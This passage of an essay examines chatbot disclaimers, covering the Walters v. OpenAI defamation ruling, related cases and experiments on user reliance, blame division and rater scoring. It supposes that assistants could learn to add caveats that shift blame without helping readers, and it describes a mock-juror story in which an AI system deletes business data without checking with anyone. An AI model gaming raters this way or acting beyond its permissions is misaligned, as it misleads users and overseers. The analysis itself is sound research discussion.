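Walters would have lost on damages even if OpenAI had never published a warning. On fault, the disclaimers supported a conclusion that also rested on unchallenged expert testimony. They mattered most to the first ground, but the court considered them there together with Riehl's past experience, his research and the messages in the conversation. The ruling does not separate the effect of the disclaimer below the text box from that of everything else Riehl knew.

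Lawyers describe the disclaimers' role differently. Benesch, a law firm, reads the court as holding that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that a reasonable reader would interpret the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb mention the disclaimers together with Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output, an account closer to the passages Goldman quotes. Goldman thinks such a weak case offers limited guidance, but adds that if disclaimers are sufficient to defeat defamation claims, this type of lawsuit is finished.

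The earlier history of the case is a reason to doubt that disclaimers are enough on their own. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI had already argued in a motion to dismiss that Riehl did not and could not understand the statement as defamatory. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County denied that motion in January 2024 without giving reasons (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). OpenAI won only after lawyers had questioned Riehl and Walters under oath. The disclaimers might not have been enough without that testimony, though an order without reasons cannot prove it. The 2025 ruling also comes from a trial court, so judges elsewhere do not have to follow it.

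A similar dispute today might depend more on the disclaimer in the footer. Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no internet connection, and he received a message saying so. A chatbot that can search the web and open links would not show that message, so a user would have less reason to suspect that it had not opened the document.

### The person who never saw the warning

In most of the product and consent cases, the person warned was also the person hurt. The Key Largo crash was an exception, but Tesla's warnings to McGee did not stop the jury from awarding damages for the harm to the two bystanders. In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI's warnings to Riehl counted against Walters, who had no chance to read them, check the answer or decide against using ChatGPT.

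Aaronson and Moreno (2026) explain in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* that terms of use are a contract with users. Riehl therefore could not have waived Walters's rights by accepting them. OpenAI did not need such a waiver, because the disclaimers affected how a reasonable reader would understand the chatbot's words, and therefore whether they were defamatory.

The footer that Riehl saw only mentioned possible errors, but OpenAI's terms also require users to check for them. As AEI quoted them in June 2025, the terms include "You must evaluate Output for accuracy" and an instruction not to rely on output as a "sole source of truth". Companies have been less exact about their own obligations. In late 2025 Aaronson and Moreno examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and found that none identified who in the company was accountable for responsible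 AI.

A warning to one person can fairly affect another person's claim if the warning works. A reader who discounts an accusation does the accused no harm, so the warning that informed Riehl also protected Walters. The problem comes when a court assumes that a reasonable reader heeds the warning but the actual reader does not, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about an applicant for a flat, and the chatbot invents a conviction for arson. The landlord ignores the warning that the chatbot can make mistakes and lets the flat to someone else. If a court decided that no reasonable reader would take the answer as fact, the applicant would have no defamation claim against the developer. She would also have none against the landlord if he told nobody else about the accusation, and she would probably never find out why he turned her down. The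 developer could have foreseen this kind of error and the landlord could have checked the answer, but the harm would fall on the applicant, who could do neither.

Other plaintiffs may have stronger facts than Walters. Benesch mentions *Starbuck v. Google*, filed in Delaware in October 2025, where the plaintiff alleges that Google's chatbot generated false accusations of sexual assault and criminal records. If strangers believed such an accusation, the developer could not rely on testimony like Riehl's.

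### The case for OpenAI's defence

Riehl, the reader in *Walters*, did everything the warnings called for. He doubted the answer, checked it, discovered the truth and published nothing. Awarding damages would have punished OpenAI for a mistake that misled nobody.

Reasonable care also seems hard to replace with another standard. OpenAI's expert, Jules White, considered it nearly impossible to predict and prevent every way a language model might make this kind of error, and said a developer cannot feasibly check each answer for accuracy as the model writes it. Walters did not try to rebut him. If developers had to pay for every false statement, however careful they had been, they might stop their chatbots from answering questions about people, and users would lose many accurate answers along with the false ones.

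AEI defends the result as good policy, arguing that the ruling encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them. If a journalist prints a chatbot's accusation without checking it, the victim has a better chance of winning against the newspaper than against the developer. Responsibility then falls on someone who has to verify one statement rather than on a developer who would have to verify millions. This makes sense for publication, but it doesn't help the applicant who lost the flat.

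The claim about reducing errors is weaker. Cason did give OpenAI credit for its research and training when she considered negligence. But if a disclaimer can defeat a lawsuit on the first ground alone, a company can get the same legal protection from a sentence that costs almost nothing. Its reasons for improving accuracy would then have to come from elsewhere, such as competition for customers.

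OpenAI also told the court that the outcome would have been the same for a newspaper, book or blog. That is plausible for damages and actual malice, where Walters had a weak case against any defendant, but harder to accept for the disclaimers. If a newspaper printed "Our articles may contain errors" on every page, a court would probably not conclude that its front page no longer stated facts.

### Air Canada, xAI and Character.AI

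Companies have had less success in other disputes over chatbots. Aaronson and Moreno cite Air Canada, which was held responsible for misinformation from its own chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page that correctly said passengers could not claim it after travelling.

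In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the company's website against another, even though the correct information was one click away. That reasoning comes close to rejecting a disclaimer like "Check important info". But Moffatt's case was much stronger than Walters's, because Moffatt had believed the chatbot's answer and lost money by acting on it. Air Canada also knew its own fare rules, while OpenAI had no reason to know anything about Walters.

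In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court attributed the statement to xAI and prohibited the company from repeating it. Like Walters, Campact was the subject of the false statement, but it asked the court to stop the claim and did not seek compensation, so it did not face his problem with damages. Warning users that a chatbot makes mistakes is a poor answer to such a request, since the company can give the warning and still correct the mistake.

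The third dispute concerned a chatbot meant to produce fiction. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) note that the company's app, Character.AI, carried a disclaimer that "everything Characters say is made up".

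Two days after the *Walters* ruling, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she let claims about the app's design proceed under product liability law. She decided only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a lawsuit, not whether the company was liable. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided how much legal weight the notice carried.

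A fiction notice suits Character.AI better than it suits a research tool, because the characters are invented. But it addresses a complaint like Walters's, about a false statement that someone might believe. Garcia's claims concerned the effect of the conversations on her son, so she did not need to show that he had mistaken the character for a real person.

### Why a fiction notice leaves moral responsibility in place

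Voinea and colleagues explain how a chatbot can influence people who know it is not real. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared engaging with fiction to a children's game of make-believe. Someone watching a horror film about snakes feels afraid without believing there are snakes in the room. One woman who had set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend said she did not believe he was real, but his effects on her life were. A notice that the character is made up would only repeat what she already knew, and would not remove those effects.

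They then apply a simple standard of moral responsibility, under which people must take reasonable care to avoid contributing to harm that a prudent person could foresee. The standard requires foresight and control, much like the capacity to prevent harm in the Path Model. A novelist controls every word before publication, but afterwards cannot watch people read the book or alter their copies. Game developers can study how people play and issue updates. A chatbot company can monitor individual conversations and change the system at any time. Replika, for example, reduced its chatbots' capacity for erotic role play after they sexually harassed users. So a chatbot company has less control than a novelist over each sentence, but more opportunity to prevent harm after release.

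Design adds to the company's responsibility. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations, tell users they missed them and look like ordinary messaging apps. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction, because it weakens the barrier between the story and the user's life. A company that designs its product this way and then adds a "made up" notice undermines its own warning. This matters most for children and other users who find it harder to separate the story from their lives.

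Voinea and colleagues recommend clearer and more frequent reminders as one measure among many, including limits on use by minors, less first-person language, less memory of personal details, testing for harmful replies and monitoring after release. If grave harms keep recurring despite these measures, they think the company may have to withdraw the product. American product law similarly puts safer design ahead of warnings.

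Their argument is philosophical, and they did not measure whether reminders or any of the other measures reduce harm. They acknowledge that monitoring tools often misread sarcasm and idioms, and that companies cannot foresee every risk. Closer monitoring would also mean more surveillance of very private conversations, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

Voinea and colleagues mainly discuss companion chatbots, but their standard can also be applied to false statements of fact. OpenAI could foresee that ChatGPT would sometimes invent accusations, though not that it would accuse Walters. Under their standard, foreseeing a general category of harm is enough to create a moral duty to take reasonable steps against it. To prove actual malice, though, Walters needed evidence of what OpenAI knew about one particular statement. A company can therefore lack actual malice in law and still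 deserve some blame if it failed to take a reasonable precaution. Walters offered no evidence of such a failure.

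## Chatbot warnings in experiments: what users rely on and whom they blame

In *Walters*, Judge Cason had to imagine how a reasonable reader would respond to OpenAI's warnings. Experiments can show how real readers respond, at least in simple tasks. Some researchers have given people chatbot answers with and without a caveat and measured how much they trust or use the answers. Others have asked people to divide the blame for harm that an AI system played a part in.

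### Sunscreen advice with and without a disclaimer

Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, tested a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's on 508 adults in Germany in October 2023. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice on buying sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a conversation about the possible health risks between a user and an invented chatbot, ChatAI. Before reading it, a randomly chosen group saw a notice that the sources of ChatAI's data were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

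All participants rated how trustworthy and objective ChatAI was and how credible its information was. The researchers expressed the results as Cohen's f, which compares the differences between group averages with the variation within each group. They had decided in advance that an f below 0.15 was too small to matter. For two groups of equal size, an f of 0.15 means their averages differ by about 0.3 standard deviations.

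| What participants rated | Effect of the disclaimer | Association with attitude to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of ChatAI | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Credibility of the information | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Objectivity of ChatAI | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The disclaimer had no statistically significant effect on ratings of trustworthiness or credibility. It slightly lowered ratings of objectivity, but by less than the minimum change the researchers had set. Participants' ratings were far more closely related to their existing views of chatbots than to whether they had seen the disclaimer.

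Many participants may have ignored the notice. About 55% failed a question checking whether they remembered being told about the chatbot's data sources. The disclaimer still had no significant effect when Greussing and colleagues excluded these people, but that left only about 230 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also suggest that the advice may have matched what people already believed, or that the notice was too general. They cite a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues as evidence that general warnings about misinformation work less well than specific ones.

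The rating scales do not seem to be the problem, because ratings in a second experiment did respond to what people knew about the source. In that experiment, 1,059 other people read equivalent information from either ChatAI or a human scientist. On the same seven-point scales, they rated the scientist 5.64 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. They rated the scientist's information 5.38 for credibility and the chatbot's 4.96. However, the larger sample also made differences easier to detect.

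Because ChatAI's information was correct, we can't tell from the null result whether a disclaimer helps people catch errors. Participants who trusted the chatbot despite the notice made no mistake, and any who rejected its information because of the notice would have been worse informed. The experiment also measured opinions about somebody else's conversation, and no participant had to decide whether to use the sunscreen.

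### The trivia game

Caveats had a much larger effect in *Relying on the Unreliable*, where participants played a trivia game with an imaginary AI assistant named Marvin. The researchers chose questions about capitals that few people know, such as Palau's. For each question, participants could either rely on Marvin or say they would look up the answer later.

In the basic version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the first words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", without a city. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the opening was confident, 86% when it was plain, and only about 10% when it expressed doubt. The researchers took these openings from phrases that real language models often produced. Reliance varied greatly from one phrase to another.

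| Marvin's opening words | Share of participants who relied on him |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little. People treated answers with plain openings, which expressed no doubt, almost exactly like ones that Marvin claimed to be sure of. This result is more reliable, and it matters for chatbots that seldom add caveats.

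The researchers then recruited 25 new people for each of three longer versions. In these, Marvin gave complete answers, and participants learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and got nothing for looking the answer up. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so somebody who always trusted him would finish with zero.

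When Marvin expressed doubt about all his wrong answers and none of his right ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded the worst-performing 20% of participants to filter out people who were not trying. Still, it shows that people can make good use of a caveat if it reliably distinguishes bad answers from good ones.

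In another version, Marvin confidently gave five wrong answers during the first 20 questions. Participants relied on such answers 73% of the time. They averaged 76% in the early rounds and only 86% later, even though Marvin's confidence once again matched his accuracy. When he instead expressed doubt about five correct answers, participants did worse at first, averaging 66%, but recovered more fully, to 98%.

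Marvin's caveats were much more accurate than those of the language models available at the time. The researchers also asked nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, to answer multiple-choice questions and indicate how certain they were. Only 53% of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32% of the doubtful ones. Checking the doubtful answers would have caught some errors, but a user who accepted every confident answer would still have been wrong on almost half of them. Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A caveat about doubt is still useful only if the model is more likely to be wrong when it adds one.

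### Why ChatAI's disclaimer did less than Marvin's doubt

The notice about ChatAI applied to everything it wrote. Readers who took it seriously would have had to check the whole conversation or stop using the chatbot. Marvin's doubt applied to one answer at a time, so participants could look up the doubtful answers and accept the rest.

The two experiments also measured different things: the one with Marvin measured reliance, and the one with ChatAI measured trust. A person can think a chatbot trustworthy and still check an answer it marks as uncertain, much as a patient may trust a doctor more for admitting that a diagnosis needs a second opinion. Marvin's players might have rated it highly trustworthy while looking up half its answers, but they weren't asked. Nor do we know whether the people who saw ChatAI's disclaimer would have been more careful if they had been buying the sunscreen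 themselves, because that experiment didn't measure reliance.

The game also made caution unusually easy. Participants lost no points by choosing to look up an answer, and it took no effort because they only had to say that they would do it later. Their pay did not depend on their score either. In the basic version, they had little to base a decision on except Marvin's opening words, whereas readers of the ChatAI conversation had a detailed and plausible explanation to judge as well as the notice. At home, probably far fewer than 90% of people would check a doubtful answer, since someone with back pain at midnight may want to take a tablet and go to sleep more than they want to take the trouble of checking.

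Whether participants saw one version or several may matter as much as any of this. Each of Marvin's players saw doubtful, plain and confident openings one after another, which made the contrast hard to miss, while each participant in Germany saw only one version of the ChatAI conversation. Laughery and colleagues found that the quality of a product warning changed people's judgements only when they saw a good and a poor label together, and something similar could have happened in these experiments.

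Neither experiment tested a caveat like the one about ibuprofen and warfarin. Marvin's openings concern whether the answer is right, while the warfarin caveat concerns advice that is dangerous for a particular group but fine for most other readers. It helps only users who recognise that they belong to that group. Players guessing the capital of Palau did not have to make that judgment about themselves.

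### From doubting an answer to acting on the doubt

Other research on blanket warnings is mixed. Greussing and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment in which Spence and colleagues made people suspicious about the accuracy of a robot that delivered news. These people found the robot less credible and were less inclined to act on what it told them. A 2025 study by Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle found no consistent effect of disclaimers on how people judged AI-written texts. Making people suspicious of a robot may be a stronger intervention than putting a routine notice next to a chatbot.

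TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes a June 2026 review of research on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as a bank or a hospital. The reviewers similarly found that warnings about invented answers had weak and mixed effects. They distinguished between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and changing one's behaviour. Most studies had measured reliance but had seldom measured doubt or checking directly.

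A warning can fail at any of these points. A user who sees OpenAI's notice might doubt the advice about ibuprofen but not bother to check it. She might check by asking the same chatbot again and get the same answer. Or she might find a web page about the interaction and misunderstand it. In each case the notice would have made her more doubtful without making her safer, yet an observer could still say that OpenAI had warned her. The risk may be greater with an organisation's own chatbot, since TechRepublic points out that users may give its answers more authority than those of a general-purpose tool.

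People's own reports of how much a disclaimer affects them are unreliable. In the 52-person survey for *The Transparency Trap*, the average rating of the disclaimer's influence was 3.12 out of 5 even for paragraphs that had no disclaimer.

### How mock jurors divided the fault

The experiments with ChatAI and Marvin did not measure how people divide the blame when a user follows bad advice. Nguyen and colleagues did measure blame, using stories with four parties: the victim, who suffers the harm; the user, who instructed the AI system; the deployer, the company that developed the system and offers it to the public; and the AI system itself. In an ordinary case of bad chatbot advice, the user and the victim are the same person, but in these stories they are different people.

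Participants first learned a simplified version of the legal test for fault. A party was at fault only if it had acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of the four stories in three phases.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among all four parties, and in the second they left out the AI system and divided it again. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise them while a calculator showed what each defendant might have to pay.

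Whether people blamed the AI system depended heavily on the story. They assigned it some of the fault in 40% of first-phase answers about the leaked manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted business data, two stories in which the company's system clearly contributed to the harm. The figures were 16% for the kidnapping scam and 10% for the weight-loss plan, which the researchers had written so that the company played no part in causing the harm.

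Some participants treated the AI system as if it had acted on its own. One assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another also blamed the AI for the deletion, but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. People with these two views could react quite differently to the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which names the chatbot as the source of error and doesn't mention OpenAI, the company that built it. The notice might encourage people to blame the chatbot rather than the company, but the researchers did not test wording like this.

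### How blame leaks from the AI system

If jurors blame an AI system that cannot be sued, its share of the blame has to go to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when some of that share goes to the user or the victim rather than the deployer. They illustrate it with three participants who each first assigned 10% of the blame for the leaked novel to its author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user who had uploaded it and 15% to the AI system.

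| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | Absolute leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| Participant A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | | 0 points |
| Participant B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | | 8 points |
| Participant C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | | 25 points |

Absolute leakage is the combined rise in the victim's and the user's shares. Participant A gave the deployer all of the AI's 15%, so the leakage was zero. Participant B raised the deployer's share by 7 points, and the other 8 went to the user and the victim. Participant C lowered the deployer's share by 10 points, so the user and the victim together gained 25 points, more than the AI system had held.

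Participant B may have scaled up the other three shares proportionally to fill the gap. To allow for this, the researchers divide each party's first share by the 85% that did not go to the AI system. The victim's 10% becomes 11.8%, the deployer's 40% becomes 47.1% and the user's 35% becomes 41.2%, which are participant B's figures before rounding. Anything the victim and the user receive beyond these shares is proportional leakage. This leakage is practically zero for participant B and about 17 points for participant C.

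The researchers left small changes out of their counts. On the absolute measure, blame shifted to the user alone in 31 of the 97 cases where the AI system had received some of the blame, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. On the proportional measure, those counts fell to 13, 10 and 3 out of 95 cases.

"Leakage" is a loaded word because it implies that the AI's share of the blame belonged to the deployer all along. There are arguments for that view, since an employer generally has to answer for an employee's careless work, and a manufacturer can sometimes be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. But Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to it, and a juror who thinks the user gave the system careless instructions can reasonably assign the user some of the AI's share.

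The study also had no control group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Every participant learned between the two phases that the AI could not bear fault, so we can't tell how much of the change came from participants reconsidering their first answers. The proportional figure of 27% is the more cautious estimate, but it has the same problem.

### The weight-loss plan and its ignored warning

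In the story most relevant to AI caveats, Mr. V, who is obese, asks a fit friend, Mr. U, how to lose weight quickly. Mr. U consults an AI system called GenAIZ, which provides a low-calorie diet with a warning that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. Mr. U passes on both the diet and the warning, and adds his own suggestion of a weekly 24-hour fast. Mr. V knows he has a kidney condition but has never told Mr. U. He ignores the warning, starts the diet and the fasting, and ends up in hospital with damaged kidneys and a $100,000 bill. He sues Mr. U and the company behind GenAIZ.

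This caveat was specific and reached the person who needed it. In the second phase, participants assigned Mr. V an average of 64.3% of the fault, although the researchers had written the story to suggest about 50%. The company received very little. In one part of the sample, 49 of 54 participants assigned it none, so most of the remaining fault presumably went to Mr. U.

The experiment cannot show whether the warning protected the company, because all participants read about the same precaution and there was no version without it. The researchers also wrote the story so that the company did not cause the harm. Participants learned that Mr. V's doctor had found the diet safe and that the kidney damage came from the fasting, which was Mr. U's idea. Under the Path Model, an agent that did not cause the harm gets no blame, whether or not it gave a warning.

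The kidnapping story supports this explanation. A scammer used a fake recording to convince a man that someone had kidnapped his wife, but nothing showed that the recording came from the company's software. The AI system gave no warning, yet 44 of 52 participants in the same part of the sample also assigned the company no blame. Evidently, the company could escape blame without a warning when people had no reason to think it had caused the harm.

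The warning may still have raised Mr. V's share of the blame. Before dividing the fault, participants had to answer whether he should have prevented the harm. The description given with the question said that he had read the precaution and should have been careful with his own health, and the researchers scored "yes" as the correct answer. It is therefore hard to know whether participants would have blamed him for ignoring the warning if they hadn't been prompted. He also knew about his condition regardless of what GenAIZ wrote and hid it from the friend who was advising him, and some participants would surely have blamed him for that alone.

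At least one participant used the precaution to defend the company. In the second phase, this person assigned Mr. V all of the fault because the AI system had recommended seeing a doctor. In the third phase, the participant still assigned him most of the fault because he "ignored the warning", but gave the company 10% because it could have trained the system to ask about existing conditions. This reason for blaming the company resembles the product law rule that a warning does not excuse a company from making a reasonable design change. If a chatbot asks about kidney disease before it recommends a diet, users don't have to work out for themselves whether a general precaution applies to them.

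Two of the other stories also include advice that the victim did not follow, although it came from people rather than the AI. The owner of the deleted business data had received two emails recommending backups, and participants gave him an average of 41.2% of the blame. The author of the leaked manuscript had forgotten his publisher's suggestion to share the book through links that do not allow downloads, and his share of the blame stayed close to the 10% the researchers intended. The stories differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but ignoring advice did not always lead to heavy blame.

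What a company tells users can also increase its share of the blame. In the manuscript story, one participant first assigned the deployer 10%, then raised this to 51%, assuming the company had led the user to believe that uploads were safe. Nothing in the story supports this assumption, and 51% was just enough to make the company liable for the whole payment under the rule the participant had just learned. Still, the explanation shows how an assurance could have the opposite effect of a warning, by giving the user a reason to be less careful.

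### What the percentages would cost

With 64.3% of the fault, Mr. V would recover about $35,700 of his $100,000 under a rule that deducts the victim's share, and nothing under a rule that bars victims who bear half the fault or more. A caveat that raised his share from 45% to 55% would reduce his recovery from $55,000 to $45,000 under the first rule and to zero under the second.

Participants rarely adjusted their findings to avoid such results. After learning a rule with a threshold, they moved a party across it in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not learn about a threshold. Together, the threshold rules made an outcome favourable to the victim about 4 percentage points more likely, a small and barely statistically significant effect. If a warning shifts blame onto a victim, jurors may do little to soften the financial consequences.

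Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies and users who were careless with generative AI should be jointly liable. The victim could then collect the full payment from the company even if most of the fault lay with a user who had no money. This would help when blame shifts to the user but not when it shifts to the victim, since the law would still subtract the victim's share first.

The participants were not a typical jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree and experience with online studies. Many people dropped out, possibly because of the screening questions on arithmetic and legal fault. The participants also worked alone from one-paragraph stories, while real jurors would hear lawyers argue over what the warning meant and whether anyone had noticed it.

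### Blame for an AI therapist

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, by Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, reports an experiment in which 298 people judged a case where a patient harmed herself a few hours after seeking help. The therapist was an AI called BeBetter in half of the conditions and a human telephone helpline worker in the other half, and responded with high, medium or low empathy. Participants then gave separate ratings from 0 to 100 to the therapist, the person who had developed the AI or trained the human, and the clinician who had recommended the service.

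Participants blamed the AI therapist about as much as the human one. When a human therapist showed little empathy, they blamed him much more than his trainer or the clinician, but with an AI therapist they blamed the AI, its developer and the clinician to a similar degree at every level of empathy. When the AI showed medium or low empathy, they also thought the developer could foresee the outcome better than the AI could. One participant wrote that the founder should have trained the software better "before playing with people's lives".

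So an AI system does not necessarily draw blame away from the company. This fits an earlier survey by Lima and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. In the leaked-manuscript example, by contrast, some of the AI's share of the blame went to people other than the deployer. But the tasks are too different to compare directly. Qiao and colleagues did not ask how much the patient was to blame, and asking participants to split a fixed total might have produced different results.

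BeBetter's developer gave the patient no warning, and the researchers did not test the effect of a disclaimer. A notice that the service was no substitute for a doctor might have reduced the developer's blame, because he could claim to have been open about its limits. It might also have increased his blame by showing that he knew a vulnerable person could come to harm. The Path Model allows for either result, depending on whether observers think a notice fulfilled the developer's obligation.

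### How to test whether an AI caveat shifts blame

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Qiao and colleagues varied the caveat, and the experiments with ChatAI and Marvin did not measure blame. These studies therefore did not test whether a caveat in an AI answer leads people to blame the user more and the company less. The best evidence for this effect still comes from labels on products such as ibuprofen and trampolines.

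A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Participants could read about a user who takes ibuprofen on a chatbot's recommendation and suffers serious bleeding because she is also on warfarin. In one group's version, the chatbot's answer would have no caveat. In another's, the same answer would appear above the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and in a third's, the answer would mention warfarin. The user would do the same thing in every version, and the chatbot's recommendation would contribute to the harm, unlike the diet in the weight-loss story. Participants would rate the user's blame and the company's blame separately, then divide 100% of the blame between them.

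The researchers could also vary whether the user in the story noticed the caveat. If participants blamed the company less even when she had not noticed it, the caveat would be protecting the company without informing her. To test how the same caveats affect people's choices, other participants would need to make a decision of their own using a working chatbot, with some answers wrong and all of them slow to check. If a caveat lowered the company's blame in the story but left these participants' choices unchanged, that would be the clearest sign that it shifts responsibility without making anyone safer.

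## How human raters and model judges score answers with caveats

Unlike mock jurors, who divide the blame after somebody has been hurt, raters score an answer before anyone has acted on it, and companies use their scores to train the assistant. If raters go easier on an answer because its caveat would leave the company less to blame, the assistant could learn to add caveats for that reason, whether or not they help readers. No study has tested this hypothesis directly. There is evidence on some of the steps, and most of it so far is against the hypothesis.

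### From imagined blame to a higher score

The hypothesis extends the Path Model of Blame to someone who has to imagine the accident. A rater scores the harmlessness of an answer that recommends ibuprofen for back pain. She imagines a user who takes the tablets and starts to bleed internally, and considers whether the chatbot or its developer would be to blame. If the answer includes the caveat about warfarin, she decides that the user could have avoided the harm and should bear more of the blame. She then gives the answer a higher score for harmlessness because the developer would seem less to blame.

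Her last step is a mistake, since an answer can reduce the company's blame without reducing the number of people injured. She may also never take the first step. The students in the product experiments had just read about a broken neck or a brain-damaged baby, but a rater sees only the answer and may never think of an injury.

Raters can also have good reasons for rewarding a caveat. The warning about warfarin will stop some users from taking a dangerous combination of drugs, so it makes the answer safer. The company may have told raters to favour caution, as OpenAI told its raters to reward epistemic humility. A caveat also makes an answer longer, and raters tend to like long answers. Higher scores for answers with caveats would therefore be weak evidence that raters had thought about blame.

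The hypothesis makes some testable predictions. A caveat should raise harmlessness scores more than overall preference scores, because preference also depends on how useful and readable the answer is. It should matter more for a hidden hazard, such as a drug interaction, than for an obvious one, such as a sharp knife. Raters should pay more attention to a caveat's quality when they compare two answers side by side, as people did with good and poor product labels.

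### Refusals, warnings, ethical remarks and doubt

Studies of ratings often count several kinds of cautious language together. "Ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin" is a safety warning, "I'm not sure what the maximum dose is" expresses doubt, "Never give somebody medicine without their consent" is an ethical remark, and "I can't give medical advice" is a refusal. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, so it isn't a caveat, and a rater can reasonably dislike it just for not answering.

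The blame hypothesis is mainly about safety warnings. It might apply to expressions of doubt, but doubt also suggests that the answer could be wrong, which lowers its value.

### What people rewarded in PRISM

PRISM is a public dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023. Online workers first rated how much they valued various qualities of an AI answer, including safety, and then held about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the worker scored each answer from 1 to 100.

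Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the scores that 1,396 of these people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 models. They counted certain phrases in each answer by computer, then estimated how the counts related to scores among answers to the same message. They controlled for answer length, position on the screen, the model that wrote the answer and several other features.

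Answers scored 2.14 points lower for each additional standard deviation of refusal or AI-disclaimer language (roughly the typical difference between answers to the same message). For caution markers such as "be careful", they scored 0.05 points higher, with a margin of error from about -0.3 to 0.4. Length had a far stronger association, with longer answers scoring 5.56 points higher per standard deviation. Researchers who don't account for length could easily mistake a preference for long answers for a preference for warnings.

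If people generally rewarded cautious wording, a sample this large should have shown it. But the caution markers are a crude measure of warnings. The list includes "risk", "safety", "ethical" and "it is important to note", so an answer about the safety record of nuclear power would count as cautious even if it contained no warning. The count also combines safety warnings with ethical remarks and ignores whether a warning was relevant. Participants may have rewarded useful warnings and penalised needless ones, leaving an average effect near zero.

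The figure for refusals is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The researchers' list combines "I cannot provide" with "as an AI language model", a phrase that can introduce a complete answer. The 2.14 points could come mostly from refusals, but the analysis doesn't separate refusals from complete answers that contain the phrase.

PRISM also allows a rough check on whether caution affects judgements of safety more than overall scores. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening answer on several qualities, including safety. Caution markers had practically no relationship with perceived safety (standardised coefficient of -0.01). This counts against the hypothesis, which implies that answers with more warnings should have looked safer. However, participants rated only the answer they had already chosen, and their safety ratings averaged 85 out of 100, so a warning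 could not have raised them much.

Chen and colleagues found no reliable evidence that people who prized safety rewarded cautious language more. For each standard deviation by which a person ranked safety above other qualities, the penalty for refusal and disclaimer language shrank by 0.40 points and the weight on caution markers rose by 0.19, but neither result was significant after correction for testing several such combinations (p = 0.56 and p = 1.00). The result for refusals and disclaimers was fairly close to significance before the correction (p = 0.06), so a small effect remains possible.

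The same safety-minded people did give relatively higher scores to models that other participants had perceived as safe. They seem to have noticed something they regarded as safety, but counting words like "caution" and "harmful" did not capture it.

Participants also differed consistently in how they scored refusal and disclaimer language, with a standard deviation of 3.43 points around the average penalty. If that variation follows a bell curve, about a quarter of people would give such answers higher scores. The researchers found no reliable variation between people for caution markers. The penalty for refusals and disclaimers was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. Caution markers had a somewhat more favorable effect on scores when the user's message was longer. One untested explanation is that longer messages may give a model more to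 warn about.

PRISM is not ideal for studying the blame effect. In 61% of the conversations, the organisers had asked participants to discuss their values or a controversial topic, so hidden physical hazards were probably rare. Participants also scored answers to their own messages, whereas a hired rater has to imagine what might happen to a stranger. The results are good evidence against a general bonus for cautious wording in 2023, but much weaker evidence about a specific warning such as the one on warfarin.

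### Expressions of doubt

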